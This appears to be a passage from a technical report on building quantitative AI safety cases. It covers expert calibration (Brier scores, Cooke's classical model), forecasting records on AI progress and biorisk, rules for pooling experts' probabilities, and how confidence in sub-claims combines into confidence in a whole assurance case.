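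Where the cautious direction is clear, as it is for D, caution on several inputs adds up. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, showed that multiplying high percentiles of independent inputs gives an even higher percentile of the result. Suppose the 10 attempts and $1 billion in the example are medians, and each has a hundredfold 90% range, like Righetti's. With skewed distributions of a common type (lognormal), the uplift could be any of these:

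| Values used for a and D | Uplift per year |
|---|---|
| Both medians | $41m |
| Both means | about $290m |
| 95th percentile of their product | about $1.1bn |
| Both 95th percentiles | $4.1bn |

Clymer and colleagues define the threshold in terms of expected harm, so $290 million is the figure to compare with it. An expert who gives a "best guess" for each input may be giving something close to the median, which would understate the uplift by a factor of seven. Using the 95th percentile for both inputs would overstate it by a factor of fourteen. If the threshold were $100 million and the uncertainty this wide, any assistant with an expected uplift between about $7 million and $100 million would then fail the test despite meeting the standard.

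Clymer and colleagues themselves warn about this danger of "crying wolf", and they leave developing reliable but less conservative evaluations to future work. *Perils of Prudence*, an article on US regulation, describes a similar habit among agencies that assess cancer risks. Given two sets of assumptions, most of the agencies would use the one that implied ten times the risk, even if it was much less likely to be accurate.

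A moderate margin would cause fewer false alarms, but then its exact size matters. The European guidance says that calling a value conservative implies it is sufficiently likely to cover the uncertainty, and that assessors should state what probability counts as sufficient. The sketch's outline doesn't state one. Even if it did, an expert who is "95% sure" might be right only 70% of the time, and the developer could find out only by comparing that expert's past estimates with what happened. The developer can skip this check only if the margin is so wide that almost nobody would dispute it.

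A developer can reduce its dependence on a and D by solving the formula for the largest a × D that meets the threshold. In the example, the assistant meets the $100 million threshold as long as a × D is below about $24 billion a year. At $1 billion per success, experts would only have to judge whether there could be more than about 24 attempts a year, which is easier than giving an exact number. If nearly all of them thought even five a year was too high an estimate, the case would be strong despite their disagreement about the exact number.

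A and D also cancel out of some comparisons. The safeguards in the example remove 78% of the uplift whatever the values of A and D. Clymer and colleagues describe the developer's aim as reducing the risk to that of a less capable system without safeguards. If both systems would face the same attempts and cause the same damage per success, the developer could show it had met this aim without estimating A or D. It would still need the success curves and the time people invest, and it would have to explain why the risk from the less capable system was acceptable.

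## Testing whether experts are well calibrated

Experts are well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. About 20% of the events they give a 20% chance should occur, and their 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten. An analyst can check this only by asking questions whose answers somebody knows or will soon know.

An expert can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest. If it rains on 90% of the first group of days and 10% of the second, this forecaster is just as well calibrated and far more informative. A third says either 0% or 100% and is wrong one day in four, which is as informative as a forecast can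 be, but badly calibrated. The same distinction applies to ranges. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams (2020) counts an expert who gives narrow ranges as more informative than one who gives wide ones, whether or not the ranges contain the truth.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Analysts average it over many questions, and lower is better. The three weather forecasters would score 0.21, 0.09 and 0.25.

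The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that experts get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If an expert believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The expert controls only the last term, which is zero when p = q. Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration. An expert who believed 20% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20% and only 0.20 for reporting 0%.

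Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, object to adding up Brier scores across questions. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads scores 0.25 on every toss, so their total is the same after 50 heads in 100 tosses as after 100 heads, although the second result all but proves the 50% wrong. The Brier score is good for comparing two people who answered the same questions, but testing one person's calibration requires comparing their stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

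### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke built such a test into a method for weighting experts, which he set out in full in 1991 and called the classical model. Analysts have since used it on nuclear accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the steps:

1. Each expert answers a set of seed questions from their own field. For each unknown quantity they give a value they are 5% sure the truth lies below, a value they are 50% sure it lies below, and a value they are 95% sure it lies below.
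2. These three values create four intervals. The analyst counts the share of true values, s, that fall in each. For a well-calibrated expert the shares should be close to p = 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
3. The analyst computes 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, and looks up the result in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the resulting p-value, the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly.
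4. Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with a background distribution. This is usually a flat one over a range that covers every expert's values and the truth, with a margin at each end. If an interval takes up a share r of that range, the score for one question is Σ p ln(p/r), and the analyst averages this over the questions.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one at which the panel's pooled distribution scores best.

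Suppose four experts answer ten seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three values for every question, and the background range is about 0 to 100. The true values are 12, 25, 33, 42, 46, 52, 57, 64, 75 and 91.

| Expert | 5%, 50% and 95% values | Truths in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8, 50, 92 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 3% |
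| Ben | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 74% |
| Chloe | 30, 50, 70 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.056 | 22% |
| Dan | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 1% |

For Ben, the statistic in step 3 is 20 × [2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)], or 0.89. A well-calibrated expert would get a figure at least that high 83% of the time. Ben's intervals cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the background range, which gives an informativeness of 0.23.

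Ana's ranges contained every true value, but they are so wide that she gets almost no weight. Dan's ranges are a third as wide as Ben's, which makes him five times as informative. However, six of the ten true values fell outside Dan's ranges, and his calibration score is about 460 times lower than Ben's, so any cut-off above 0.002 would remove him.

Ten questions can establish little about an expert's calibration. Chloe's 90% ranges missed four times when they should have missed about once, yet she would still pass the test at the usual 5% level. More questions help, but slowly. In the simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), some experts gave ranges only 65% as wide as they should have been. With 30 seed questions unrelated to each other, the test caught 65% of these experts.

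### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies, and performance weights scored better in all but one. But the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same objection to Cooke's earlier tests, and adds that judging the result by calibration times informativeness may favour performance weights, because they are set using the same product.

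Cross-validation deals with the first problem. The analyst sets the weights using 80% of the seed questions, scores the pooled distribution on the other 20%, and repeats this for every possible split. With ten seed questions there are 45 splits, each tested on two questions. Performance weights did better on this test in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur with a probability of about two in ten million.

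Performance weights score higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and informativeness because they give narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, the average calibration score was slightly worse with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54), but informativeness improved by more than enough to make up for this. A safety case may need a different trade-off, because a distribution that is too narrow can understate the probability of the bad outcomes that the case is about.

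Other researchers got weaker results when they left out one seed question at a time. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies and none across a later set of 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the tosses come out half heads and half tails. Both experts deserve equal weight, so the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The pooled probability of heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the method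 scores badly on every toss.

In 2015 the dispute turned to what evidence could settle it. Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments would show whether weighting experts unequally is useful. Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that their evaluation had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later tested whether differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained everything, a real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. So some experts are consistently better than others, at least across the questions in a single study.

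About three-quarters of the 530 experts in those studies would fail the calibration test at the 5% level. Calleo argues that the test is too harsh when seed questions are related. If ten questions ask about terrorist attacks in ten regions, a global wave of attacks that no one expected can make an expert wrong on all ten. In Calleo's simulations with 30 related questions, the test failed up to 39% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. In three real studies on political violence, conflict and oil, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

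Correcting for this still leaves most experts with scores below 0.05. Calleo recalculated the scores in 45 published studies as if each had half as many seed questions, and the share of experts below 0.05 fell from 75% to 53%. In the simulations, performance weights worked better without an optimised cut-off, reducing error on new questions by 13–19% compared with equal weights. Optimising the cut-off put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and brought little or no improvement.

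### Seed questions for AI risk

A seed question should resemble the target question, which is the one the analyst cares about, and the expert must not be able to look up the answer. Analysts don't have a set of AI-enabled catastrophes to draw seed questions from. Cooke and colleagues suggest thinking of the target question as an experiment that would be possible in principle but not in practice. There is often a similar experiment whose results are still unpublished, and the analyst can use it for a seed question.

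For a cyber risk model, the analyst could ask experts to predict a new AI model's unpublished test scores, the result of an ongoing uplift study, or next year's total of reported ransom payments. An expert who will judge how often criminals get malware to work with an AI model's help could first predict how often volunteers succeed at a harmless version of the task.

Questions about AI also tend to be closely related. If models improve faster than expected, forecasts about a dozen benchmarks will fail together. In Calleo's model, if the errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.5, no number of those questions is worth more than about seven unrelated ones. An analyst would do better to mix questions about benchmark scores with questions about trial results, crime figures and company decisions.

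### The 2025 study of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk included a question whose answer soon became known. Its panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

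The panel started from the experts' median estimate of a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 and judged how this would change if AI reached various capabilities. The median rose to 1.5% for the case where AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

In the scenario where AI helps non-experts make influenza virus, safeguards cut the median from 1.25% to 0.4%. Those safeguards included jailbreak protection, DNA screening, and keeping the most advanced models' weights private.

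Most of the panel expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched it. Most of the experts were therefore off by at least five years on a test in their own field.

The panel's own figures would then suggest a risk nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. But later in 2025 the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the two groups had different members and answered slightly different questions. Still, it raises the possibility that people give a test less weight once a model has passed it. That casts doubt on estimates of the form "if a model passes this test, the risk will be that", including the Cybench panel's.

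### Predicting a laboratory trial

The institute surveyed those 77 people in order to have them predict the randomised trial by Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, some with language models and the internet and others with only the internet. The forecasters estimated what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. These are the median forecasts and the results, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them:

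| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions. The trial's result is noisy, since the percentages come to about five successes in one group and four in the other. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* pooled data from the trial and estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even so, the forecasters had expected a clear benefit, and the main result did not show one.

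In one study, experts predicted that a model would do well on a written test later than one actually did. In the other, they overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help a novice with lab work. An analyst therefore cannot correct expert estimates by assuming that experts always underestimate AI. The second result also suggests that the inference gap between a benchmark and real harm was wider than most of the experts thought, at least for those models.

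### The record on AI progress

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a longer record. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of these questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

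| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress, though the four outcomes share one cause and so are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, they expected direct-air capture to remove dozens of times more carbon dioxide in 2024 than it did. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts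 was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

The institute's later project, a three-year panel called LEAP, surveys experts about AI every few months. In August and September 2025, 277 experts took part in the panel's second survey (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These problems are among the most famous in mathematics.

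Murphy and colleagues also noted that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel has started to revise its views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth survey, the first to repeat a question from the initial survey.

### From answerable questions to catastrophes

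The main objection to all such tests is that skill at answerable questions may not carry over to forecasting rare catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. Similarly, the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial put the chance of a large outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, a small gap given how widely the forecasts varied.

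These results mean that an analyst could not have used the short-run scores to choose between a high and a low estimate of the risk. They do not prove that good forecasters are bad at judging catastrophes, because nobody knows the right answers.

Calibration on rare events is also almost impossible to test directly. Suppose an expert gives a 0.1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and the true chance is 1%. The chance that none of them happens is still about 5%, by the same arithmetic as in zero-failure testing, so exposing a tenfold error reliably would take about 300 questions. On a single event that does not happen, the Brier scores for 0.1% and 1% are 0.000001 and 0.0001, a difference too small to notice among the scores for ordinary questions. Cooke's seed questions avoid this problem only because they ask about the middle 90% of a distribution, and a catastrophe usually lies outside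 it.

The best reply is that a safety case rarely needs one expert to judge a catastrophe in a single step. A risk model splits that judgement into smaller quantities, some of which are close to questions whose answers can be checked. An uplift trial can test estimates of how much a model helps a novice, and security companies' records can test estimates of how many attacks a gang launches. These tests can also reveal poor calibration, even if passing them is only weak evidence of good calibration. If virologists expect 40% of novices to succeed and 5% do, there is good reason to widen their ranges on the next laboratory question, regardless of how much one trusts their views on epidemics.

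Calibration tests cover only part of the risk model. No trial measures how many people would attempt mass murder with a model's help, or how many would die in an epidemic that has never happened. In the safeguards sketch by Clymer and colleagues, these are the inputs a and D, which multiply the whole result. A developer could report calibration scores for the experts who estimated the other inputs, and state that no comparable test exists for a and D.

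## Pooling experts who disagree

After testing a panel's calibration, an analyst may still have five different answers to a question for which the risk model takes only one. Performance weights settle how much each expert should count. The analyst also needs a rule for combining the answers, and there are four common ones:

- **Mean.** Add the probabilities and divide by the number of experts, n.
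- **Median.** Take the middle answer.
- **Odds pool.** Convert each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p). Multiply the odds together and take the nth root, so that the pooled odds are (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then convert back with p = o/(1 + o). This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests is the most natural way to think of it.
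- **Agreement by discussion.** The experts talk until they settle on one answer, as in SHELF.

The table applies the three formulas to the panel's final answers on the fourth Cybench task and to two invented panels judging a rare harm.

| Experts' answers | Mean | Median | Odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 55, 60, 33, 33% | 48.2% | 55% | 48.0% |
| 0.1, 1, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.001, 1, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.2% |

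On the Cybench task, the mean and the odds pool are nearly equal, as they usually are when no answer is close to 0% or 100%. The median is higher because three of the five experts belonged to the more worried group. Two more experts who answered 33% would have lowered the median from 55% to 33%, but the mean only to 44%.

For the rare harm, the choice of rule can decide the outcome. If the developer's threshold is 2%, the first invented panel's mean of 3.7% is above it, but the results from the other two rules are below it. Nearly all of that mean comes from the expert who said 10%. Any one of three experts can push the mean above 2% by answering more than 6%, whatever the other two say.

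The odds pool is sensitive to very low estimates. When the lowest estimate drops from 0.1% to 0.001%, the pooled figure falls by a factor of almost five, and an estimate of exactly zero would make it zero. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert at 0.1% and another at 50%, whose odds pool is about 3% and whose mean is 25%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* presents this as taking experts seriously when they give low probabilities. That is an advantage if they have strong evidence, but hardly anyone has evidence that separates one in 1,000 from one in 100,000 for an attack that has never happened. The expert with the most influence may therefore just be the one who took the least care in choosing a very small number.

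### What each rule keeps and breaks

Two experts might agree that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, which could come from a cyberattack or a pathogen but not both. One gives 1% to the cyberattack and 9% to the pathogen, and the other gives the reverse. The mean for each route is 5%, and the two means add up to the 10% that both experts believe. The odds pool for each route is 3.06%, and the two add up to only 6.1%. In statistical terms, the odds pool, unlike the mean, does not respect marginalisation. Medians can fail in the same way. An analyst who used the odds pool on each scenario and added the results could report a lower risk than anyone on the panel believes.

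When new evidence arrives, the mean depends on whether the update comes before or after the averaging. Suppose two experts put a harm at 1% and 10%, then see a test result that both consider ten times as likely if the harm will happen than if it won't. If each expert updates first, they reach 9% and 53%, with a mean of 31%. If the analyst averages first and then updates, the result is 37%. The odds pool gives 25% in either order. This independence from order is called external Bayesianity. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), a rule that pools each outcome separately before rescaling can have this property only if it is a weighted version of the odds pool with weights that sum to one.

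*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) adds that averaging experts' probabilities does not preserve independence, which affects any model that multiplies the probabilities of separate steps. For example, one expert might give an attacker a 90% chance of success at each of two steps and another 10%, with both regarding the steps as independent. Their probabilities for the whole attack are then 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging their probabilities at each step first gives 50% per step, or 25% for the whole attack. SaferAI's simulation draws all the values in a run from the same expert, which corresponds to averaging the whole-attack probabilities, the method that gives 41% here.

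*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that no pooling formula can both respect marginalisation and be externally Bayesian. It also cites an objection by the statistician Dennis Lindley and others that a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. This objection is fair for an opinion survey but weaker for a safety case, because the developer acts on the pooled number as if it were its own belief.

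### When each rule is right

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out which rule gives the correct probability, depending on how the experts arrived at their numbers. The analysis mostly covers two experts answering a yes-or-no question.

The mean is correct when the two answers describe different cases, only one of which applies. For example, suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if they mean the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%.

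If the experts have independent evidence about the same case, the mean and the odds pool both give probabilities that are not extreme enough. The correct method is to multiply the experts' odds and divide by the odds they both started from. For example, if two experts began at 1% and separate evidence raised each of them to 10%, their combined probability is about 55%. If both had read the same report, it would still be 10%, because the odds pool is exact when the evidence is fully shared.

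Tammet and colleagues also simulated the effect of using the wrong rule. In one simulation, two models with independent evidence judged whether an answer was faulty, and the system then decided whether to pay for a human review. When a review cost half as much as the loss it could prevent, the mean, the odds pool and the multiplication rule led to the same decisions. When it cost a fifth as much, using the mean raised the avoidable cost by about 10%. Thresholds for serious harm are much lower than a fifth, and the rules differ more at such low thresholds.

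Forecasting data mildly favour the odds pool. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared rules on 69 geopolitical questions, and the odds pool beat the mean and the median. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the odds pool had an average Brier score of 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. The differences are small and the questions concern fairly ordinary events, so these results are little guide to which rule is best for a one-in-a-thousand harm.

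Some tournament analysts also "extremise" the odds pool, multiplying the pooled log-odds by a number above one. Tammet and colleagues note that this improved scores in the tournament studies they cite. Extremising corrects for forecasters who are individually too cautious, and it would be reckless in a safety case without evidence that the panel's members are too cautious. Doubling the log-odds would turn the 1.0% in the table into about 0.01%.

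Unlike any formula, discussion lets experts withdraw answers that rest on mistakes. It also affects which formula suits the remaining answers. After a good discussion the experts share most of their evidence, so multiplying their odds would count it several times. If they still disagree because they have different theories of how attacks work, the mean is the natural choice. If they agree on the theory and differ only in how they turn it into a number, the odds pool or the median makes more sense. An analyst usually has to read the experts' written reasons to tell which case applies.

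### Why ten experts are worth fewer than ten

Averaging reduces error because one expert's mistakes partly cancel another's. Experts on AI risk often read the same evaluations, trained in the same few places and know one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of n experts is

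(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the experts' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the variance of their average is σ²/n. Otherwise the panel is only as good as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent experts. Ten experts are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, and 1.8 if it is 0.5. Adding more experts helps very little, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 for a correlation of 0.2 and 2 for 0.5.

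An analyst cannot detect this problem from the experts' answers, because a shared error moves all of them together and leaves their spread unchanged. If an analyst estimated the error in ten experts' average answer from the spread alone, and the true correlation between the experts' errors was 0.5, the real error would typically be 3.3 times the estimate. Close agreement may therefore mean that the experts have strong evidence, or that they all relied on the same source.

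Tammet and colleagues tested a case of partial sharing, in which two sources shared one observation and each had another of its own. No single adjustment to the odds pool gave the correct answer in every case, because the right correction depended on what the observations were. It therefore helps to ask experts which reports, tests and incidents they relied on. An analyst can also estimate how correlated the experts' errors are by checking whether they miss in the same direction on seed questions.

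### Two clusters or one number

The mean of 48.2% for the fourth Cybench task is almost seven percentage points from the nearest expert's answer. Group A averaged 58% and Group B 33%, because they disagreed about whether puzzle skill carries over to real malware work. This resembles the Cambridge example, where one of two readings is right, so the correct average would weight each group by the probability that its argument is right. The panel's mean instead weights them three to two, because three people from Group A and two from Group B were still answering.

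When experts' estimates fall into two clusters, there is good reason to report both, with the argument for each. Readers can then apply their own weights, or notice that a particular experiment would settle the disagreement. With only a few experts, a gap can appear by chance, so an analyst should report two clusters only when the experts' reasons differ as well as their numbers.

The case for a single number is that a developer must either release the model or not, and the formula for expected harm takes only one chance of success. If the analyst reports two, somebody will still combine them, perhaps by picking the more convenient one. Expected harm is also proportional to the chance of success, so someone who thinks each group's argument is equally likely to be right can use 46% for today's decision and get the same result as calculating expected harm for each group and averaging.

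But a developer also has to decide whether to wait and learn more, which requires both clusters' estimates. An experiment on whether puzzle skill transfers could move the estimate to nearly 58% or nearly 33%, and a reader who saw only "46%" couldn't tell that the experiment was worth running. A sensible compromise is to check the decision against each cluster's estimate first. If both estimates are on the same side of the threshold, the pooling rule doesn't matter. If they are on opposite sides, the safety case should report both estimates, the pooled figure, and the pooling rule. The developer should have fixed that rule before seeing any answers.

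### The 272-expert Delphi study

One pooled number can combine many separate judgments, as the largest recent panel on AI risk shows. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in three online rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The study used two scenarios, one with no new efforts to reduce AI risks and one with "pragmatic" efforts. The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and who was responsible for dealing with each risk.

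The panel's mean probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic efforts, both estimates fell to 12%.

Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's answers along with anonymous comments. The study doesn't report how far the estimates then moved, so it is unclear whether the feedback changed many minds. The survey filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which made it easy to keep them. Some of the feedback also included an AI-written summary of the comments, which gave everyone who read it a new shared source.

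The experts still disagreed sharply at the end about the probability of catastrophe, and a mean can hide such disagreement. For example, if 20 out of 100 experts said 80% and the rest said 5%, the mean would be 20%, the odds pool 11% and the median 5%. The study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, comes from resampling the experts' answers, so it indicates how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar people. It does not address the disagreement or include any error the experts share. About 120 experts claimed knowledge of that risk, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.2, their mean would be about as precise as that of five independent experts.

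Shared error is a serious possibility. Some experts nominated colleagues and others nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, according to the study. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a far more extreme outcome (800 million deaths instead of one million).

Even a perfectly pooled answer from this panel could not serve as the estimate for one model in a safety case. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons programme to a lone criminal with a chatbot. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide, and experts may have had different outcomes in mind. The 21.0% also covers all AI systems worldwide over five years. A developer needs to know how much risk its own model adds,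 with its own safeguards, compared with a world in which criminals can use the models already available. Dividing 21.0% among the models on the market would not give that figure, because the experts never judged how much any of them contributes.

The ratings are more useful earlier, for choosing which risks to model in detail. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" are strong candidates because the panel rated both among the most severe risks and still put their likelihood above 10% after pragmatic efforts.

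## From confidence in each claim to confidence in the whole case

Pooling a panel's answers gives a developer one probability for each leaf claim and side-claim it asked about. But the decision to release a model depends on the top claim, which may be several levels higher, so someone has to derive confidence in that claim from these probabilities.

Barrett and colleagues try this on their seven-day shutdown fragment, which expands part of the cyber template. They use Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. The developers' *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) assesses a safety case from four perspectives: its logic, its probabilities, its response to objections and the risks that remain. Reviewers calculate probabilities only after agreeing that the sub-claims and side-claims together guarantee the parent claim, so the probabilities don't have to account for bad reasoning.

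### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Suppose a claim C rests on a side-claim W and sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ, and treat C as true exactly when all of them are true. Then

P(C) = P(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ).

If the claims are independent, so that learning whether some are true tells us nothing about the others, this is the product of their probabilities:

P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

The other rule starts from doubt, which is 1 minus confidence. C fails if at least one supporting claim fails. Adding up the separate doubts counts any situation in which two claims fail together twice, so the sum can be too large but never too small:

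1 − P(C) ≤ [1 − P(W)] + [1 − P(S₁)] + … + [1 − P(Sₙ)].

Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% therefore gives a lower bound on confidence in C. If the sum exceeds 100%, the bound is zero.

This inequality is the union bound from elementary probability, and it holds however the claims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise list the sum of doubts as needing no assumptions about dependence. Developers can therefore use it even though they usually don't know how their claims are related. The sum is exact only when no two claims can fail together. If two claims each carry a 10% doubt, the chance that at least one fails is 20% if the failures exclude each other, 19% if they are independent, and 10% if they always happen together. Barrett and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the bound assumes independence and that the sum is exact when the failures are independent.

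### The seven components

The fragment has three leaf claims, each with its own side-claim, plus a side-claim for the step that combines them. All the values are invented.

| Component | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Side-claim for the monitoring evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.1 |
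| Side-claim for the revision evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The model goes offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Side-claim: the emergency test resembled real conditions | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Side-claim: each activity starts as soon as the last one ends | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Product of confidences; sum of doubts** | **0.17** | **1.5** |

The product rule gives a confidence of 0.17 that the developer would detect an attack and take the model offline within seven days. The sum of doubts gives zero. The three leaf claims alone would give 0.43 under the product rule and 0.3 under the sum of doubts, so much of the loss of confidence comes from the side-claims.

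Barrett and colleagues then ask how confident a developer would have to be in each component to reach 95% overall. If all seven have the same confidence p, the product rule gives p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. Under the sum of doubts, each component can have a seventh of the 5% total doubt, so p is 99.29%. The two results are close because joint failures are very rare when each doubt is small.

Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% confidence to be extremely difficult to achieve for any claim in the fragment, which is only a small part of a full case. If a case had 100 equally doubtful components, each would need about 99.95% confidence. By the rule of three, checking that an expert who states 99.3% confidence is right at least that often would take more than 400 independent judgements without an error.

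The figure of 0.17 is probably too low, even if every input is right. The calculation treats each sub-claim as necessary, but the parent claim can be true when one of them is false. If detection took two days, revision three and shutdown one, the developer would miss the one-day target for detection and still finish in six days. The components may also succeed or fail together, since the same team and budget could support all three activities. The chance that all seven hold would then be higher than the product, though it could not exceed 0.6, the confidence in the weakest component.

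Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and found that the product is exact for the three main sub-claims, without any assumption of independence. Their reason is that the activities happen in sequence, so each figure already assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded, as in SaferAI's estimates for the steps of an attack. (They get 21.8%, because they leave out the last side-claim.)

### Why a more thorough case scores lower

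Under either rule, adding a claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, or leaves it at zero. If the developer had omitted the side-claim about delays between activities, the product would have been 0.22 instead of 0.17, and if it had omitted all four side-claims, 0.43. Its procedures would have been the same in each case. An unstated assumption in effect gets a confidence of 100%, so a regulator who compared two developers' totals could favour the one that had admitted fewer doubts.

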